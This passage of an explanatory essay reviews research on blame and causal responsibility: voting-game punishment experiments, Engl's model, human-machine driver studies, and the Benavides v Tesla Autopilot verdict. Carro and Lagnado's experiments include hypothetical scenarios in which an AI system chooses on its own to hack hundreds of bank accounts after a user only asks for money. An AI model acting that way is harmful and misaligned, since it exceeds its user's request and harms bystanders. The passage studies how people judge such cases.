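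A second experiment, with 24 people, suggests that bad intentions strongly affected punishment. The proposer could either give everyone £1 or propose £3 for each decision maker and 50p for each recipient. Recipients assigned proposers of the unfair division about 13 to 15 deduction points on average, and the other decision makers only about 1 or 2 each. Proposers were punished about as heavily when the others voted the plan down and everyone received £1, even though the proposal had then cost the recipients nothing.

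Duch and colleagues wanted to know whether people punish proposers because they are a convenient target for anger or because they seem influential. They asked 1,004 people in the UK to guess how five decision makers with different preferences had divided £30 between two charities. The guesses tended to be closer to what the proposer wanted, so people do think that proposers have more influence. This belief gives them a reason to hold proposers responsible when an unfair plan passes, but it does not explain why recipients punished proposers whose plans failed.

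### Engl's model

Engl (2022), in *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution*, tries to predict such punishments by combining two judgements. The backward-looking judgement, which builds on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, is about how close someone was to being pivotal, given what happened. The forward-looking one is about how close they could have been expected to be when they first acted.

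Backward-looking part = expected value of 1 / (1 + d)

Forward-looking part = the same value, calculated when the person first acts

Overall responsibility = γ × forward-looking part + (1 − γ) × backward-looking part

Here d is the smallest number of other people whose plans would have to change to make the person pivotal in the counterfactual sense. If no such change exists, responsibility is 0. A plan covers what someone would do in every situation, including those that never arose, so the backward-looking part can also involve uncertainty. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, depends on the person making the judgement.

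If the votes in the three-voter game are fair, unfair and unfair, the third voter faces a split and could secure the fair division, so both parts of that voter's responsibility are 1. The second voter is also pivotal in retrospect, because a fair vote would have completed a fair majority, so the backward-looking part is 1. But third voters in this position chose the unfair division only 63 per cent of the time, so the second voter's expected responsibility for an unfair result at the time of voting is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0 = 0.63. With both parts weighted equally, the second voter's responsibility is the average of 1 and 0.63, or about 0.81.

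| Voter | Backward-looking part | Forward-looking part | Overall responsibility for the unfair result | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fair) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Second (unfair) | 1 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1.83 |
| Third (unfair) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |

The first voter's score is above 0 because a different first vote might have led the others to vote differently. But the first voter also made the fair division more likely, so Engl offsets the score with an equal amount of responsibility for that division. The model therefore predicts no punishment.

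The but-for test treats the two unfair voters alike. Engl's model distinguishes them because the second acted while a fair result was still possible, and it would distinguish John and Hank in the same way. If, as before, Hank was 90 per cent likely to override John's mistake, John's responsibility for the death is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and Hank's is 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which only looks forward, gave John 0.1.

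Engl tested the forward-looking part separately with 60 participants. In the scenario, two people, A and B, choose between two options at the same time, and an event happens if their choices match. Both choose the first option, so the event happens. When B had been 90 per cent likely to choose that option, 88 per cent of participants called A "very" responsible, compared with 27 per cent when B had been only 10 per cent likely to choose it. Participants earned money for giving the most common answer, so they were reporting what they thought others would say.

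The model does worse when an unfair vote fails. After votes of unfair, fair and fair, it puts the first voter only 0.10 points from neutral, but receivers took 1.33 points from that voter. The model's figure is low because the others might have voted differently if the first voter had voted fair. Engl accepts that receivers are unlikely to have considered this possibility. The model also assigns no responsibility to third voters whose unfair votes came after the outcome was decided, although receivers took about 0.9 points from them.

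Across all the sequences in the three-voter game, Engl's measure explained about 26 per cent of the variation in punishment, barely more than the simpler measure of whether someone voted for the unfair option while the result was still open. In the five-voter experiment, each person's vote alone predicted punishment better than Engl's measures or an earlier measure by Bartling and Fischbacher, which resembles Spellman's model.

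### Avoiding the deciding vote

Voters with real stakes also have a reason to avoid blame, unlike characters in a story. In the three-voter game, 43 of the 72 voters chose the unfair division every time they had the deciding vote in third place. Yet when they voted second after an unfair first vote, nine of these 43 voted for the fair division, although a second unfair vote would have decided the outcome. They probably hoped that the third voter would choose the unfair division and take the blame.

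This strategy was profitable because the lighter punishment outweighed the risk of ending up with the fair division. Second voters in that position could expect 7.75 points on average if they voted fair and 7.10 if they voted unfair.

The five-voter experiment produced similar behaviour. Of its 90 voters, 63 had chosen the unfair division when deciding alone. When these 63 voted third after two unfair votes, they completed the unfair majority 51 per cent of the time. When they voted fifth after a tie, and could no longer leave the decision to anyone else, they chose the unfair division 65 per cent of the time.

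Receivers could not tell whether a voter chose the fair option out of fairness or to leave the decision to the next voter. When the second voter in the Zurich game voted for the fair option and the third then completed the unfair majority, receivers deducted an average of 0.07 points from the second voter and 2.39 from the third.

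## People and machines that share control

The story of John and Hank was one version of a larger experiment. Awad and colleagues were mainly interested in cars with one human driver and one machine driver. Awad and Levine give two commercial examples. Toyota's Guardian lets a person drive and overrides that person in an emergency, so the machine is the last actor. Tesla's Autopilot does most of the driving while a person watches and takes over when necessary, so the person is the last actor. Comparing the two arrangements lets us separate the effect of acting last from the effect of being human.

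### The two-driver experiments

In the first three studies, participants read about a bad intervention, in which one driver wrongly overrides the other, and a missed intervention like the one in John and Hank's story. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame for the pedestrian's death and how much each had caused it. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so Awad and colleagues combined them.

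When one driver wrongly overrode the other, participants mainly blamed the driver who intervened. In Study 1, which had 786 participants, a machine that wrongly overrode a person received an average blame rating of 83.9, and the person received 19.3. When a person wrongly overrode a machine, the person averaged 86.9 and the machine 16.2. The driver who intervened acted last and also made the only mistake, so these results fit both the last-opportunity principle and the idea that people blame the main contributor.

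The missed intervention is a better test because both drivers err. These are the averages from Study 1:

| Main driver | Secondary driver | Main driver's rating | Secondary driver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.4 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

Participants rated John and Hank, the pair in the top row, half a point apart. The last-opportunity principle predicts a higher rating for Hank. If people instead blamed the main contributor, and took that to be the main driver, John's rating should have been higher. The result is closest to the but-for test and the formal definitions of actual causation, which treat both failures as causes. It also counts against the sampling models, which predicted that Hank's failure would seem more of a cause than John's.

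The averages could be equal even if individual participants did not judge the men equally, for example if half favoured one principle and half the other. Hank's better knowledge of the danger and John's larger role in driving might also have cancelled each other out.

In the mixed pairs, the human got the higher rating in either role. Most of the gap came from lower ratings for the machine, which averaged about 68 when paired with another machine but 57.2 or 53.4 when paired with a person, although it did exactly the same thing. The human ratings changed much less with the type of partner, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of blame.

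Awad and colleagues checked whether people excused the machine because they thought it less capable. That was not the reason, since participants rated human and machine drivers as about equally competent, both before and after reading about the accident. People may also have excused it because they prefer voluntary human acts to physical events as causes, as Hart and Honoré thought. But it is unclear whether people regard driving software as a physical cause, an agent or something in between.

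### What changed between the two versions

The 2018 version reported effects of acting last of −1.4, −11.0 and −0.2 points in the three studies, and only the effect in Study 2 was significant. The −11.0 figure describes only machines, because the statistical model let the effect of position differ between humans and machines. In Study 2, machines averaged 59.5 as main drivers and 48.5 as secondary drivers, while humans averaged 72.8 and 70.2. Participants were more lenient towards a machine that failed to correct a person than towards one that made the original mistake, but they treated humans in the two roles almost the same.

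The 2020 version used a simpler model, which estimated one effect of position for both kinds of driver, and added two studies.

| Study | People in the analysis | Effect of being human | Effect of acting last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: all four pairings | 786 | +16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2: mixed pairs | 382 | +17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3: mixed pairs facing a dilemma | 389 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| 4: mixed pairs in a mock news report | 375 | +10.7 | −0.1 |
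| 5: as Study 4, with a representative US sample | 2,000 | +2.6 | +1.4 |

Only Study 2 shows a clear effect of acting last, and it is the opposite of what the last-opportunity principle predicts. The effects in Studies 1 and 3 are barely significant at the 5 per cent level and go in opposite directions.

The researchers changed their conclusion about Study 3, in which the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. In 2018 they analysed 586 people and found that being human raised the main driver's rating by 2.3 points, but the effect was not significant. They concluded that the difference between humans and machines might not extend to dilemmas. For the journal version they dropped the participants who had rated the car's programmer, which left 389 people. With the simpler model, the effect of being human was 3.6 points and significant.

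Awad and Levine describe Study 5 as a replication of their main finding, and 33 of the 40 demographic groups they compared did blame the human more. But the difference was only 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, about a seventh of the difference in Studies 1 and 2. Studies 1, 2 and 4 all recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and Study 4 found a difference of 10.7 points using the same kind of mock news report as Study 5. The size of the difference may therefore depend a good deal on who the participants are.

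Study 2 also included cars with a single driver, either human or machine. When a person driving an ordinary car killed a pedestrian by failing to swerve, the car or its maker still received an average blame rating of 36.3. When a fully automated car did the same, the person inside received an average of 32.6. As in the coin game, people assigned some blame to someone who had no opportunity to prevent the outcome.

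### Later studies with mixed results

The data for these studies date from 2016 to 2019, and Awad and Levine wondered whether the leniency towards machines would last as people grew used to them. Carro and Lagnado (2026) review later research in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* and conclude that the evidence is mixed and depends on the setting.

Two of the studies they cite, Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), found that people blamed automated vehicles more than their human drivers. Awad was an author of both, so the change in findings is not just a disagreement between research groups. Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found that people also tended to hold AI systems more responsible in everyday collaboration.

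The results for two-driver cars cannot safely be treated as a general rule that people blame the human. In healthcare, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found fairly similar judgements of humans and AI systems. In farming, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. Because the tasks and the mistakes differed, these studies do not establish that attitudes to machines have changed over time.

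### An AI system at the end of a causal chain

Carro and Lagnado's own experiments concern causal chains in which a person's conduct prompts an AI system to act. In their story, Henry Brown uses a widely available AI system, which then hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank. The AI acts last in every version, but they differ in who chooses the goal and who chooses the means. About 160 people from the UK and the US each read one version and rated both Brown and the AI from 0 to 100.

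| What happens before the hacking | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions his need for campaign funds and the AI chooses both goal and means | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When Brown specified the crime, participants rated him as more of a cause than the last actor. This reverses the finding about human instigators and executors, where the person who carried out the attack got the higher rating. Necessity does not explain Brown's higher rating. Participants put the chance of the loss at about 24 per cent without him and 22 per cent without the AI, which was not a significant difference.

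Carro and Lagnado explain this by autonomy. A hired attacker can refuse, but people may see an AI given precise orders as a tool under its user's control. The experiments on manipulated agents fit this idea, because participants were lenient towards a killer whose mind someone else had controlled with a drug.

Between the top two rows of the table, the AI gains the freedom to choose the means, and Brown's request becomes innocent. Either change could explain his lower rating. In the bottom row, the AI has still more freedom because Brown asks it for nothing, yet the ratings hardly change. This suggests that people may care less about how much freedom the AI has than about who chose to commit the crime.

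#### Swapping the roles

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado had the AI give the instruction and the person do the hacking. The table compares the causal ratings with those from the original versions.

| Instruction | Who gives it | Who does the hacking | Instructor's rating | Executor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Person | AI | 82 | 62 |
| Hack the bank | AI | Person | 56 | 84 |
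| Make money | Person | AI | 51 | 80 |
| Make money | AI | Person | 27 | 93 |

Swapping the roles of the person and the AI showed that, when the instruction was to hack the bank, being human affected ratings far more than acting last. Moving from instructor to executor raised the person's rating by about 2 points and the AI's by about 6. The person was rated about 26 points higher than the AI as instructor and about 22 points higher as executor.

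When the instruction was only to make money, the executor got the higher rating in both versions. But the executor had also decided to commit a crime, so this is weak evidence for the last-opportunity principle. People were again harsher on the human. A person who chose to hack the bank received an average rating of 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice.

#### Adding the developer

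Carro and Lagnado then added the company that had developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where he asked only for money, the company had skipped the tests and Brown left the AI unsupervised.

Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions, although its conduct came well before the hacking. Its causal rating did not differ significantly from Brown's when he had ordered the crime, or from the AI's when the AI had chosen it. The developer's presence lowered Brown's ratings, especially when he had asked only for money, but changed the AI's little. Causal superseding might explain part of this pattern, since the developer had broken a norm and Brown had done little wrong when he asked only for money. It does not explain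 why the AI's ratings changed so little.

Some philosophers and lawyers worry that sufficiently autonomous AI will create a responsibility gap, where the people who deploy it may no longer be responsible for what it does. Carro and Lagnado think their results count against this. The results do show that people still name human causes when an AI chose the harmful act, but ratings cannot settle whether the humans they name deserve the blame.

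#### Dividing the AI into parts

Acting last had a clearer effect when both agents were machines. In a final experiment, a language model planned the hacking and a separate software tool carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, the tool's average causal rating was 78 and the language model's was 69, a significant difference. This resembles the result for two humans, where the executor is rated higher than the instigator. When Brown had ordered the hacking, the tool was still rated higher than the language model, but the difference was smaller and not significant.

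In the version where Brown asked only for money, dividing the AI in two also cut his own rating from 51 to 25. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the agents they are told about. If so, a lawyer could affect how much a jury blames the user by describing a product as one system or as several.

### Benavides v Tesla

A real case allows a rough comparison with these experiments. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the system limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides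 Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was badly hurt.

McGee had a real last opportunity to prevent the crash. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds before reaching it at the car's speed. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the collision. He also knew that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs.

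The case against Tesla mostly concerned its earlier choices. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but it let the feature work on roads like this one. The car had penalised McGee for inattention 23 times in three months, yet Tesla had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Tesla had also claimed in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there was no evidence that McGee had seen it.

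The car detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it neither warned McGee about them nor braked. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency brake, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that the brake should have worked.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) offers a rule for systems in which an AI passes difficult cases to a human reviewer. If the AI decides a case alone and a human would have avoided the error, the rule assigns responsibility to the AI and whoever designed the alerts. The rule suits a reviewer who sees only the cases the AI passes on, but McGee had to watch the road all the time. The missing alert therefore did not remove his duty, although it may have made him less likely to fulfil it.

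Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she held that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed two claims but let a jury decide whether Tesla had designed the car defectively and whether it had failed to warn of the risks.

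#### How the jury divided the fault

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee was not a defendant, but his share still reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the figures.

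| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensation for the harm | About $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent of it | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla must pay | About $243 million |

The jurors assigned the larger share of fault to McGee, the last actor, but he was arguably also the main contributor, since he had chosen the speed and taken his eyes off the road. We therefore cannot tell from the verdict which of the two ideas, if either, influenced them. But the verdict conflicts with a strict last-opportunity rule, which would have put the whole loss on McGee. Tesla argued for that result after the trial, in a motion that called him the sole cause of the injuries.

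In the closest match from the two-driver experiments, a machine is the main driver and a person, as secondary driver, fails to intervene. Converting the average ratings into shares gives the machine's side 44 per cent in Study 1 and 46 per cent in Study 2, somewhat more than Tesla's 33 per cent. But the person in those stories was not speeding or looking for a phone, and McGee was more than a secondary driver because he also controlled the car's speed.

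Awad and Levine had predicted that juries would be too lenient towards carmakers when both the driver and the machine made mistakes. They compared this with the period before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for crash injuries because people blamed crashes on driver error. The jury's division of fault is compatible with their prediction, but the $200 million in punitive damages does not seem lenient. According to Fortune (2025), carmakers developing self-driving features feared that future juries would hold them liable even when drivers had been reckless.

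#### What one verdict can show

The verdict shows that an American jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the driver admits that he could have prevented the crash, but one case is not enough to establish how often juries will do so. It is also unclear from the 67 per cent figure whether the jurors were responding to McGee's last opportunity, his phone, his speed or the fact that he was human.

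By contrast, the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking (Marquette Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). According to Fortune (2023), the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the system had malfunctioned and turned the steering wheel too far, while Tesla blamed "classic human error". That dispute was largely about what the car had done, whereas in *Benavides* the main facts about McGee's conduct were not in doubt. *Benavides* was also the first of these cases in which the victim was outside the car. A juror who thinks a drunk driver's side should recover nothing may still think a bystander should be compensated.

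Criminal courts have had few chances to consider the question. A commentator at Marquette Law School knew of only two drivers prosecutors had charged over crashes involving misuse of automated driving. In one case, the driver had overridden Autopilot with the accelerator, as McGee did. In the other, the car ran a red light and two people died.

Judge Bloom upheld the *Benavides* verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she thought that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. That month the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them to about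 $129 million.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, disputes the finding of liability itself. The plaintiffs had argued that the car also needed a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The business groups reply that such features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. If the court accepts this, Tesla will escape liability because its car was not defective, and the court will not need to decide how much McGee's last opportunity should count.
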